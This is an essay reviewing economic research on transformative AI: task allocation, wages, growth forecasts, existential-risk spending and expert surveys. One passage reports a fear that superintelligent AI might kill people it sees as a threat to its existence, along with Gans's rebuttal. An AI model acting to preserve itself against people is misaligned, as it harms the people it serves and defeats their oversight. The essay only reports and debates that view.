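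Three chapters are about knowledge. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig ask whether AI could make central planning work, and Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan describe how algorithms could turn a scientist's hunches into testable hypotheses. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet warn that AI could undermine its own sources. If a machine passes on a journalist's findings perfectly and for free, nobody has a reason to pay for the reporting, and eventually there is less reporting to pass on. In the last part, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood write about taxation, and Charles Jones writes about the risk of extinction.

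The volume does not cover the whole agenda. Judging by the table of contents, no chapter is mainly about military power or rivalry between states, which the draft agenda discussed at length. Most of the chapters describe a world that already has transformative AI, so they are less useful for understanding the transition.

### Genius on demand

When Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb organised the Toronto conference, they treated AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper and leaves judgment to people. In their new chapter, *Genius on Demand* (2025), AI can also work out things that nobody knows. *Genius on Demand* places all the questions an organisation might face along a line from 0 to 1, where only the question in the middle has a known answer. Neighbouring questions have similar answers. Routine workers, such as a paralegal applying precedent, guess from the known answer, so they become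 less reliable as questions get further from it. Beyond some distance, a guess is worse than no answer. Geniuses work out each answer from scratch and always get it right, but this takes more effort the further the question is from the known answer.

If a perfect answer that takes no effort is worth 1, the value of an answer is

- 1 − d/q from a routine worker, and zero beyond q,
- 1 − ηd² from a human genius,
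- 1 − η_AI d² from an AI genius, where η_AI is at least as large as η.

The table shows what this means if q is 0.25, η is 1 and η_AI is 2, numbers chosen only for illustration.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Before AI, human geniuses are scarce, so a sensible manager gives them questions at a distance of about 0.25, where routine workers stop being useful and geniuses add most. The hardest, most distant questions go unanswered. Then AI geniuses arrive in unlimited numbers. At first the manager leaves the routine workers where they are, moves the human geniuses to the most distant questions, where their lead over the AI is largest, and gives the AI the rest. Later the manager gives the AI the routine questions as well.

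In the model, routine workers keep some of their work only if η_AI is greater than 1/q². Since q is less than 0.5, η_AI must be greater than 4, and an AI that inefficient would cost more than its answers were worth on the furthest questions. So any AI good enough to be useful across the whole range replaces every routine worker. The model's assumptions nearly guarantee this result. The result also depends on AI costing no more to use than a person. If giving a question to an AI cost 0.1 more than giving it to a routine worker, routine workers in the example would keep the easiest 5 percent of all questions. Before AI, they could usefully answer half.

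Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb admit that treating AI as an independent worker may miss its most promising use, working with people. Their model also leaves out wages, so it shows who would do which work but not what anyone would earn.

Luis Garicano, the chapter's official critic, added prices in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), arguing that what people earn depends on what is still scarce once AI is plentiful. If there are more worthwhile problems than computers to work on them, computing time is valuable, people are paid for saving it, and nobody is unemployed. If there is more than enough computing power but every task still needs a person to take responsibility or do something physical, all the income goes to workers, and their wages become more equal. People who know less than the AI lose their jobs only if computing power is plentiful and the AI can work alone. In that case,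 the income goes to whoever owns the scarce opportunities.

Even that outcome requires another condition, because firms can create new tasks for AI. Suppose an AI solves 90 percent of the problems it attempts, and each solution is worth $1. If turning a customer's vague need into a clear, checkable task costs 30 cents, firms will keep creating tasks until computing time is scarce again and rents for 60 cents per task. Garicano shows that wages then stay above zero, though they may still be too low to live on.

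Garicano uses radiology as an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and within a year AI models were beating radiologists on some tests. Demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record levels. Garicano's explanation is that legal liability and the variety of real cases keep a person involved. All of Garicano's outcomes are consistent with the "country of geniuses" that the organisers asked everyone to assume, so that assumption alone does not determine whether anyone loses a job.

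### What a 1 percent risk is worth

Charles Jones's chapter is the furthest from the NBER's usual subjects. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he writes that the question at first seemed "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". He found an approach in the Covid pandemic, which threatened Americans with a death rate of about 0.3 percent and led them to give up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP to limit the damage.

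American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million. The figure summarises how much people pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to prevent one death among them, a statistical life is worth $10 million. By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual American output of about $85,000 a person. If that risk lies ten to twenty years ahead, spending 5 to 10 percent of income every year to avoid it could be reasonable, even for people who care only about themselves.

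The $100,000 is the most that removing the entire risk could be worth. How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves, so Jones built a model with these baseline assumptions:

- AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, ten years from now.
- Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
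- Only people alive today count.

In the model, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or roughly $4.6 trillion a year for the United States. This would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

| Change to the baseline | Recommended spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
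| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Future people count, equal in number to those alive now | 29.5% |

The assumed risk is low compared with AI researchers' estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Nobody knows how well the spending would work, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The average recommendation was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed called the paper "admirably bold" in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, and argued that economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data.

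However, the baseline result is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind it. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of one year's GDP but removes only two thirds of that risk, so the cost is about four times the benefit. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. With both in the same units, the baseline assumptions imply that optimal spending is zero.

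Correcting the units does not defeat the argument, because the recommended spending depends so heavily on the size of the risk. At a risk of 5 percent, the corrected model recommends spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. But the case for enormous spending now depends on accepting something like the AI researchers' estimates, rather than the cautious 1 percent that made the paper so striking. The editors' introduction to the volume repeats the figure of around 16 percent.

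Judith Chevalier, the official critic, raised a different objection. *Existential AI risk* (2025) calls Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the threat, seemingly "incontrovertible", but doubts that any society would pay. Chevalier compares the threat to asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. She puts the American cost of learning to deflect them at $3 billion, a generous estimate, and estimates that the work cut the ten-year risk of a collision devastating the United States by about 12 in a million. Across 340 million people, that implies a value of only about $750,000 a life. At that price, avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth $7,500 a person instead of $100,000.

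Governments' low spending on asteroid defence does not show that they should spend so little. It may not reflect what voters want either, since sixty percent of Americans said in a 2023 survey that asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. Chevalier suggests that people find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that each country hopes another will pay. Both problems could be worse for AI, because no one can calculate its danger the way astronomers calculate an orbit, and because a country that holds back its AI industry gives up income that its rivals can collect.

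Tom Cunningham, a former OpenAI economist, recalled that nobody at the workshop had seriously countered Jones. That fits Chevalier's comment, which accepts the main conclusion and questions whether anyone will act on it. It also suggests that participants didn't challenge Jones's numbers as hard as economists would challenge any other proposal to spend a sixth of national income.

Joshua Gans did offer a counter-argument, though to the risk itself rather than to the calculation. *i think we will be ok* reports that quite a few people there, mostly from Silicon Valley, saw a good chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone because it might see people as a threat to its existence. Gans replied that people value AI too much to slow it down and, for the same reason, won't want to switch it off, so it need not fear them. This argument addresses an AI that kills in self-defence, but not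 one that harms people in pursuit of some other goal, or people who use AI to make weapons, which Gans considers the more pressing danger.

### From frameworks to advice

The NBER does not allow policy recommendations, but *The Digitalist Papers* had no such rule. The first volume, in September 2024, was about AI and American democracy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab released the second on 11 December 2025. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the second volume's editors were Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Agrawal, the economist Daniel Susskind and the computer scientist Alex Pentland.

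At least five of the NBER chapters have counterparts by the same authors among the 21 essays, and some of these essays also give advice. Agrawal and Gans, for example, suggest temporary exemptions from regulation so that organisations can learn to use a sudden supply of genius. Other contributors propose giving everyone a share of the capital that AI makes valuable, a safety net that expands automatically as jobs disappear, and a cross-border dividend, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”* (2025). Economists from RAND, a policy research organisation, and their colleagues use game theory to look for ways out of an AI race between the United States and China, a subject largely missing from the NBER volume.

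The contributors were also more varied. They included OpenAI's chief financial officer, the chief of staff at Anthropic, Google's former chief executive, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The programme in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) lists the investor Steve Jurvetson among the speakers at the launch. He had talked to the NBER's economists about superintelligence over lunch in 2019, and was now on the main programme.

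Some of this activity has become permanent. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists the economics of transformative AI among its standing research areas. The University of Virginia has an Economics of Transformative AI Initiative with Korinek as faculty director, according to an author note at the bookseller Schweitzer Online. According to its *Brief #13*, the Windfall Trust has since held another workshop, this one in Washington, for more than 40 economists, technologists and policy specialists, and the *Wall Street Journal* covered it.

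The idea also reached a central bank. In June 2025 the Dallas Fed, one of the regional banks of the Federal Reserve, published *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr. The article charts American output per person since 1870, with several possible paths to 2050. On one path, superintelligent AI makes output rise almost vertically. On another, labelled "extinction", output falls to zero. The chart spread widely, and Moneywise reports that a co-founder of Anthropic shared it and a Deutsche Bank strategist built a note to clients around it.

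The political scientist Sean Richey objected that the two dramatic lines came from no model or data, and in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* he calls them narrative arcs in what should be a piece about economic data. Wynne and Derr were showing what people in the technology industry thought possible, and their article carries the usual notice that its views are not the bank's. Their own central forecast, quoted by Thornhill in *Who's right about AI*, was that AI might raise growth in output per person to 2.1 percent a year for ten years, compared with an average of about 1.9 percent since 1870.

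## Why do many economists still expect modest growth?

Economists defend modest forecasts like Wynne and Derr's in two ways. Some doubt that AI will soon be able to do most work. Others think it might, but doubt that the economy would turn this ability into much faster growth. Progress since 2024 has weakened the first argument, but it is still unclear how quickly AI's abilities raise output.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

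In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel prize later that year, estimated that AI would raise TFP by less than 0.7 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on those tasks. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got an estimate ten times as large. The table takes both sets of inputs from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

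| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could do or help with, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| **Tasks affected** | **4.6%** | **30%** |
| Saving in labour costs on each task | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| **Saving in total costs** | **14.4%** | **22.8%** |
| **Rise in TFP over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |

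Most of the difference comes from the first two rows. Acemoglu based the inputs on the evidence available at the time, including a study of where computer vision was worth its cost and experiments with early AI assistants for writing and customer service. Acemoglu lowered the estimate to about 0.53 percent because those experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. AI would learn harder tasks more slowly, because success in them depends on context and is difficult to measure.

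That argument about hard tasks largely explains why Acemoglu's projection and Korinek's differ 25-fold, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. AI that writes fluent marketing copy has automated a job, but only about 0.17 percent of American workers are copywriters. The two economists disagree about whether AI will ever learn the complicated work that makes up most of the economy.

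Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. AI can do far more than it could when he chose them, and its use is spreading faster than they imply. Korinek and colleagues think AI was doing 1.4 percent of work in mid-2026. If that is comparable with the 4.6 percent Acemoglu expected after ten years, AI reached nearly a third of his figure in about two. Even in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, TFP rises by 0.7 percent in six years, instead of Acemoglu's ten.

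The forecast of modest growth has held up better than the assumptions behind it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but writes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the signs are "debatable and not large". Two years of data cannot confirm a ten-year estimate, especially while adoption is still growing quickly.

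Acemoglu signed the statement of July 2026 but still doubts that AI is on the way to general intelligence. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), he calls the capabilities of current models impressive but suggests that the laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence". He argues that autonomous behaviour doesn't prove intelligence, because plants and insects also pursue goals on their own. Most of the other reasons to expect modest growth don't depend on this view.

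### Weak links in research

Acemoglu's formula counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, so it leaves out whatever AI contributes to research. Benjamin Jones, who had reviewed Davidson's report, models that contribution in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), a chapter for the NBER's conference that year. In Jones's model, research consists of many tasks, and weak performance on some limits the gains from improving others, as in the bottleneck formula for production. Jones uses an elasticity of 0.5 in the main examples, partly because an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields found bottlenecks in all of them and a value of about 0.5 in the typical field.

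People account for about two thirds of research spending, and machines and materials for the rest. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast, because people would still have to do the rest of the work. Even that overstates what AI could do, since laboratories also need microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings. If AI could do only half of what the machines do, making it infinitely good would speed up research by 44 percent.

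The results change dramatically once AI takes over tasks that people do now. The table shows the maximum speed of research if machines are infinitely good at every task assigned to them.

| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed of research |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times today's |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. In these examples, machines must take over slightly more than half of human research tasks to meet that definition, however intelligent they are. Even Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not qualify if people still had to do more than half of those tasks. If machines took over 60 percent of the tasks, they would have to be roughly 100 times as productive as today's machines. At 80 percent, they would have to be only about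 10 times as productive.

In Jones's model, progress can be very fast, but its speed depends on how much of the research AI can do, which varies by field. Nearly all the work in pure mathematics and software design is thinking, so superintelligence could speed up those fields enormously. Drug development and particle physics also need experiments, so they might speed up only modestly. AI's successes in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about how soon it will transform medicine.

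Jones also points out that computers already do some research tasks far faster than people. A computer can solve in a minute a large statistical problem that would take Jones a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, looks for the same pattern in the wider economy. It estimates that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. The tasks that people still do are the weak links that limit overall growth.

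A March 2026 reply, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in this model improve all tasks generally, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a solution is worth most. This model also leaves out AI that improves AI, which is central to the model by Davidson and colleagues.

### A billion little bottlenecks

The economist Matt Clancy argued that firms have always had good reasons to automate whatever was holding them back, yet growth has stayed near 2 percent. He was debating Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher at MIT and Epoch AI, in *The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023). They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent once AI can do most or all human tasks, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

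Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. Much work is physical, and farming and medical research cannot simply speed up because crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. Some jobs leave no records for AI to learn from, so it might have to learn them at the pace of an apprentice. Drugs need approval, buildings need permits, and people may insist on human judges, teachers and performers. Some uses of AI would also cancel each other out, for example if rival advertisers or political parties used it against each other.

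Besiroglu responded to several of these arguments. He argued that engineers could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs almost at once instead of waiting a year between attempts. The cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60 percent a year, so effective restrictions on AI would soon require surveillance on an unprecedented scale. The potential gains would also give people strong reasons to change or avoid any rule that blocked them.

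Clancy replied that no single obstacle had to be decisive, because different ones would slow different industries. An industry without obstacles might progress explosively, but its products would become cheap and make up only a small share of GDP. Clancy also thought some of the answers were circular, because they assumed that AI would be powerful enough to overcome political resistance when its power was in dispute.

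They also disagreed about why earlier automation had not raised growth. Besiroglu argued that each earlier machine had automated a small part of production and forced firms to make expensive changes around it. AI that could do whatever people do would automate many tasks at once and require less reorganisation. Even if people still did a quarter of all tasks, ten times as many digital workers might raise output as much as doubling all human labour. By the end, Besiroglu thought any probability between 25 and 75 percent was reasonable.

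History suggests that reorganisation is slow. Will Rinehart, a policy analyst, gives several examples in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (Rinehart, 2024). American factories began to use electricity in the 1890s, but it did not overtake steam until around 1920 or replace it until the 1940s. Tractors took another 20 years to spread from the Wheat Belt to the Corn Belt. Automatic telephone exchanges took nearly a century to replace hand-operated switchboards. Rinehart expects AGI within a lifetime, but argues that explosive growth requires firms and consumers to adapt to it almost immediately.

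Carollo and colleagues found that AI use was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites research linking weak growth to a slowdown in the spread of ideas from the most productive firms to the rest. If that is the main problem, millions of AI geniuses could produce many more ideas without raising growth much.

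Measured effects might also be small because the statistics miss some of AI's output. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* describes a study that found American AI computing capacity growing by more than 200 percent a year, and quality-adjusted AI output growing even faster. Little of this growth shows up in GDP. If official figures miss much of AI's output, they might also miss it during explosive growth, and economists and technologists could then look at the same economy and both think they had been right.

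### Chips, power and factories

Even firms that want to adopt AI immediately need equipment to run it on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists who expected moderate growth pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who makes a similar point about ordinary growth. He argues that a century of growth at 3.5 percent a year would make the world economy about 30 times as large, and that there are not enough of the resources people now use to support that.

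Ege Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine such objections in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023, revised 2024) and found that few came with numbers. They estimated how cheap AI workers would have to be for explosive growth. If an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, it would cost about $15,000 at the chip prices they used. In their simplest model, which has no technical progress, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if AI workers cost that little and people save at least 20 percent of their income, as many Western countries have done. Delays of a few years between investing and having working equipment lower growth only slightly.

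The calculation assumes that AI needs no more computation than a brain to do the same work, and that chip prices don't rise with demand. Prices of memory chips and other data-centre parts have risen during the present boom, according to Carollo and colleagues. American spending on AI computing also cannot keep growing at its recent pace for long. It rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, according to the study that Import AI describes, and at that rate it would reach about a tenth of GDP by 2028.

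Investment in AI also competes with other investment. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that the data-centre boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. The economy was already close to full employment, so some of the extra demand pushed up interest rates, which discouraged investment in housing and similar industries. This estimate covers the effect of building the data centres, but not of whatever they will later produce.

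Computing power may also limit AI research itself. AI laboratories need it for experiments, and every digital researcher they run leaves less of it for them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a laboratory short of computing power should run no copies of a digital researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best human. The argument does not apply to AI with better judgment than any human researcher, which the article says may arrive soon.

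Besiroglu argued that a resource can rule out explosive growth only if the economy depends on it, nothing can replace it, and even a huge effort would fail to increase its supply tenfold. Few resources meet all three conditions over a century, but many could over ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and they count energy, land and capital among the credible obstacles. An economist could accept those odds and still expect ordinary growth in the 2030s.

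### Who would buy it all?

A lack of customers could also limit growth, even in an economy that has the machines. Martin Ford, who writes about automation, argues that a fully automated mass-market economy must eventually decline, because the workers who lose their jobs are also the people who buy its products. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on Alex Imas's blog, discusses this argument.

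Economists usually reply that the lost wages become income for the owners of machines. Total demand falls only if the owners neither spend nor invest that income and the government fails to make up the difference. So far AI has added to demand. Furman estimates that the data-centre boom and the rise in share prices have together raised American GDP by 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. But the boom has not yet put large numbers of people out of work, so it is not a test of Ford's argument.

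Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul identifies a different problem in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The paper argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment. Consumers would buy a smaller share, which could leave too little reward for developing better AI. The economy might therefore slow down even if all income were spent or invested.

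Suppose investment rose from 20 to 60 percent of output. Consumers' share would fall from 80 to 40 percent, but they would still spend more than before if output more than doubled. AI companies can also earn money by selling to other businesses, as chip makers do now. How much consumer demand limits growth therefore depends on how fast output grows and whether business customers can replace consumers for long.

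### Moll and Imas's case for 4 to 5 percent

Ben Moll, a macroeconomist, and Alex Imas accept most of what AI's builders say about the technology. They call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun, citing OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), they argue that advanced economies are extremely unlikely to grow by more than 10 percent a year in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

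These economists are responding to predictions from people close to the AI companies. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year. That reading seems too literal, since two doublings in a decade require only 15 percent a year.

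They first suggest asking how rich people will be in 15 years and working out the growth rate from the answer.

| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |

Even a change as large as doubling everyone's income in 15 years would require growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth would also take time to rise. If it stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average about 6 percent for the next ten to double incomes in 15 years.

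People judge what is plausible by the growth they are used to, and someone in 1700 would have found modern incomes absurd. If a growth forecast seems absurd, that can alert people to how large a claim they have accepted, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground. It suggests that they differ less about AI than about the beliefs they held before considering it.

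Moll and Imas accept that economic theory allows explosive growth, and they show how to produce it with an extended version of the Solow model, the growth model undergraduates learn. In the ordinary version, output depends on capital and labour, and capital's exponent is about a third. Doubling the machines then raises output by only 26 percent, because the same number of people must work with twice as many machines. Each further investment adds less output, until new machines only replace those that wear out.

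Automation raises capital's exponent in the production function. With an exponent of 0.9, doubling the machines raises output by 87 percent, and with an exponent of 1 it doubles output. Growth can then take off within a few years, as it can when machines build machines. Moll and Imas show that a few harmless-looking numbers are enough to produce this result. They doubt the assumptions behind those numbers and list five that they say must all hold. The last column of the table below gives a rough judgment of whether more capable AI would be enough to remove each obstacle.

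| Assumption | What could go wrong | Would better AI be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Automation is fast and covers the whole economy | Firms adopt slowly, and robots lag behind software | Only partly |
| People keep spending heavily on what machines make | Spending moves to work that still needs people or scarce materials | Only partly |
| Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | Income and demand fall short, so firms do not expand | No |
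| No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value | Attacks damage companies or infrastructure | No, and it could make attacks worse |
| AI automates research, and technology advances explosively | Experiments or computing power hold research back | In some fields |

The second assumption explains much of why impressive technology might produce only modest growth. Suppose automated industries grow by 30 percent a year and everything else by 2 percent. If people spend half their money on the automated goods, the economy grows by 16 percent. But if those goods become so cheap that people spend only a tenth of their money on them, the economy grows by only 4.8 percent with the same technical progress.

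The rest of the money would go to things machines could not yet provide. Moll and Imas mention "messy" jobs, which combine many different tasks, and relational goods, which people value partly because another person provides them. Land and other scarce physical inputs could also take a growing share. Better AI could do more of the messy jobs, but people would still want human therapists and houses by the sea.

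Some of these assumptions are less necessary than Moll and Imas suggest. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches double-digit growth with almost no help from AI research. The model that Potlogea and Ho describe reaches it long before full automation, though only with enormous investment. Fast enough automation can produce a few years of double-digit growth before spending moves elsewhere.

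The essay is also more convincing about what is unlikely than about what to expect instead. Moll and Imas say that the uncertainty is enormous and that 4 to 5 percent is not a forecast. If their five assumptions hold only in part, growth could as easily be 3 or 8 percent. Growth of 4 to 5 percent is modest compared with what people at AI companies predict, but it would be at least twice the American average and would double incomes in about 15 years.

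Some economists suggest that people in the AI industry might expect too much growth because they assume the rest of the economy is changing as fast as their own workplace, want the predictions to be true, or are too attracted to the mathematics of growth theory. This may well be right, but economists have biases too. They spent two centuries correctly telling people not to worry about machines, and it is hard for them to stop.

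Moll has bet $40,000 on the argument. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll loses if American real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others have put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and the investor Andrew Ho. At those odds, the bet makes sense for MacAskill's side if they think the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, and for Moll's side if they think it is lower, which is a much weaker claim than "extremely unlikely".

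### Tool or worker?

People who write about AI safety often complain that economists treat AI as a better tool, when the important possibility is that it becomes a new kind of worker. If firms can copy that worker, labour is no longer scarce.

Acemoglu's formula can't be used to judge whether AI will cause explosive growth, because it rules that out whatever numbers are chosen. Even if AI did every task in the economy and reduced labour costs to zero, the formula would give a one-time rise in TFP of only 53.5 percent, because that is labour's share of costs and the formula doesn't include machines building more machines. Economists intend such formulas for small changes, and Acemoglu was estimating a small one.

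Erdil and Besiroglu make a related criticism of some of the objections they reviewed, such as the objection that people might strongly prefer goods and services produced by humans. They suspect that this objection underestimates AI that could replace people across a wide range of work.

Economists can answer that they have been modelling AI as a worker since Hanson did so in 2001. Moll and Imas's own model produces explosive growth when machines replace labour. But they reject treating AI as if a million new people had joined the workforce. Unlike those people, AI software cannot do manual work on its own, and its earnings go to its owners, who may invest them or spend them differently than workers would.

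Clancy's more general answer is that economists built their models to explain an economy that grows by about 2 percent a year. The further they apply a model beyond that experience, the more likely one of its simplifications is to matter. Clancy trusts the models when they predict faster growth, but not their estimates of how much faster. This argument gives equal reason to doubt confident predictions of explosive growth and confident predictions that growth will stay below 10 percent.

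The complaint is a fair criticism of Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, but not of Moll and Imas. They disagree with AI's enthusiasts mostly about physical work and work that customers want a person to do. Cheap robots that could build houses and look after patients would remove many of their objections, but it is hard to predict from AI's progress in mathematics when such robots will arrive.

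## What do economists and financial markets now expect?

Most economists who give numbers expect slower growth than the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas suggest as a baseline. In the most detailed survey so far, the median economist forecast American growth of 2.5 percent a year for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Yet the same economists thought AI would probably improve a great deal by 2030. Surveys and market prices are better evidence of expectations than the statement of July 2026, which doesn't show what its signers expect because, as Fortune (2026) points out, it isn't "a set of predictions".

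### Sixty-nine economists

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. It invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them finished a questionnaire that took about eight hours and paid $100 an hour. After checking which respondents belonged to its target groups, the institute kept 69 economists and 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research). It also surveyed 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments.

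The economists surveyed do not represent the whole profession. Forty-three work on growth and technology and 24 on AI. Only two came from the list of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, whom the institute tried to recruit. The respondents were also younger and more often European than the people invited. The institute corrected for experience and continent, and this changed the results little, but it could not correct for the traits that make someone willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts. The survey is therefore good evidence of what interested specialists think, but weaker evidence of what economists in general think. Open Philanthropy funded it, and its authors include Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, who have both worked on models of explosive growth.

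Respondents judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| Scenario | Freelance software work | Research | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of the jobs that take a person a day | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Can unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
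| Moderate | AI can do almost all jobs that take five days | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Do the dishes as fast as people | 47.4% |
| Rapid | AI outperforms all freelance software engineers | Years of research take months or days | Can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

Some of these abilities have arrived since the survey closed. AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, roughly what the slow scenario required by 2030. In pure mathematics, AI has done in weeks what would have taken people years, as in the rapid scenario. Robots have improved more slowly. Many respondents expected this unevenness. Those who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly assumed AI would advance faster in cognitive work than in robotics.

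### Similar views of AI, different views of growth

The next table shows each group's median growth forecasts. "Expected" means a respondent's overall forecast, and "if rapid" means their forecast assuming the rapid scenario happens.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth to 2030, expected | Growth to 2030, if rapid | Growth in late 2040s, expected | Growth in late 2040s, if rapid |
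|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI experts gave nearly the same odds of substantial AI progress. They disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and the gap widens over time. If progress is rapid, the median AI expert expects almost two percentage points more growth by the late 2040s than the median economist does.

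Even 2.5 percent is fairly optimistic by official standards. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute compared put growth in the late 2020s at between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. A rate of 3.5 percent would also be high. The United States last sustained it for a decade between 1992 and 2001, according to the institute's summary. But the rapid scenario describes machines that surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks for the same cost. In several of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, something close to that produces growth of 20 percent or more, and no group's median forecast came near that rate.

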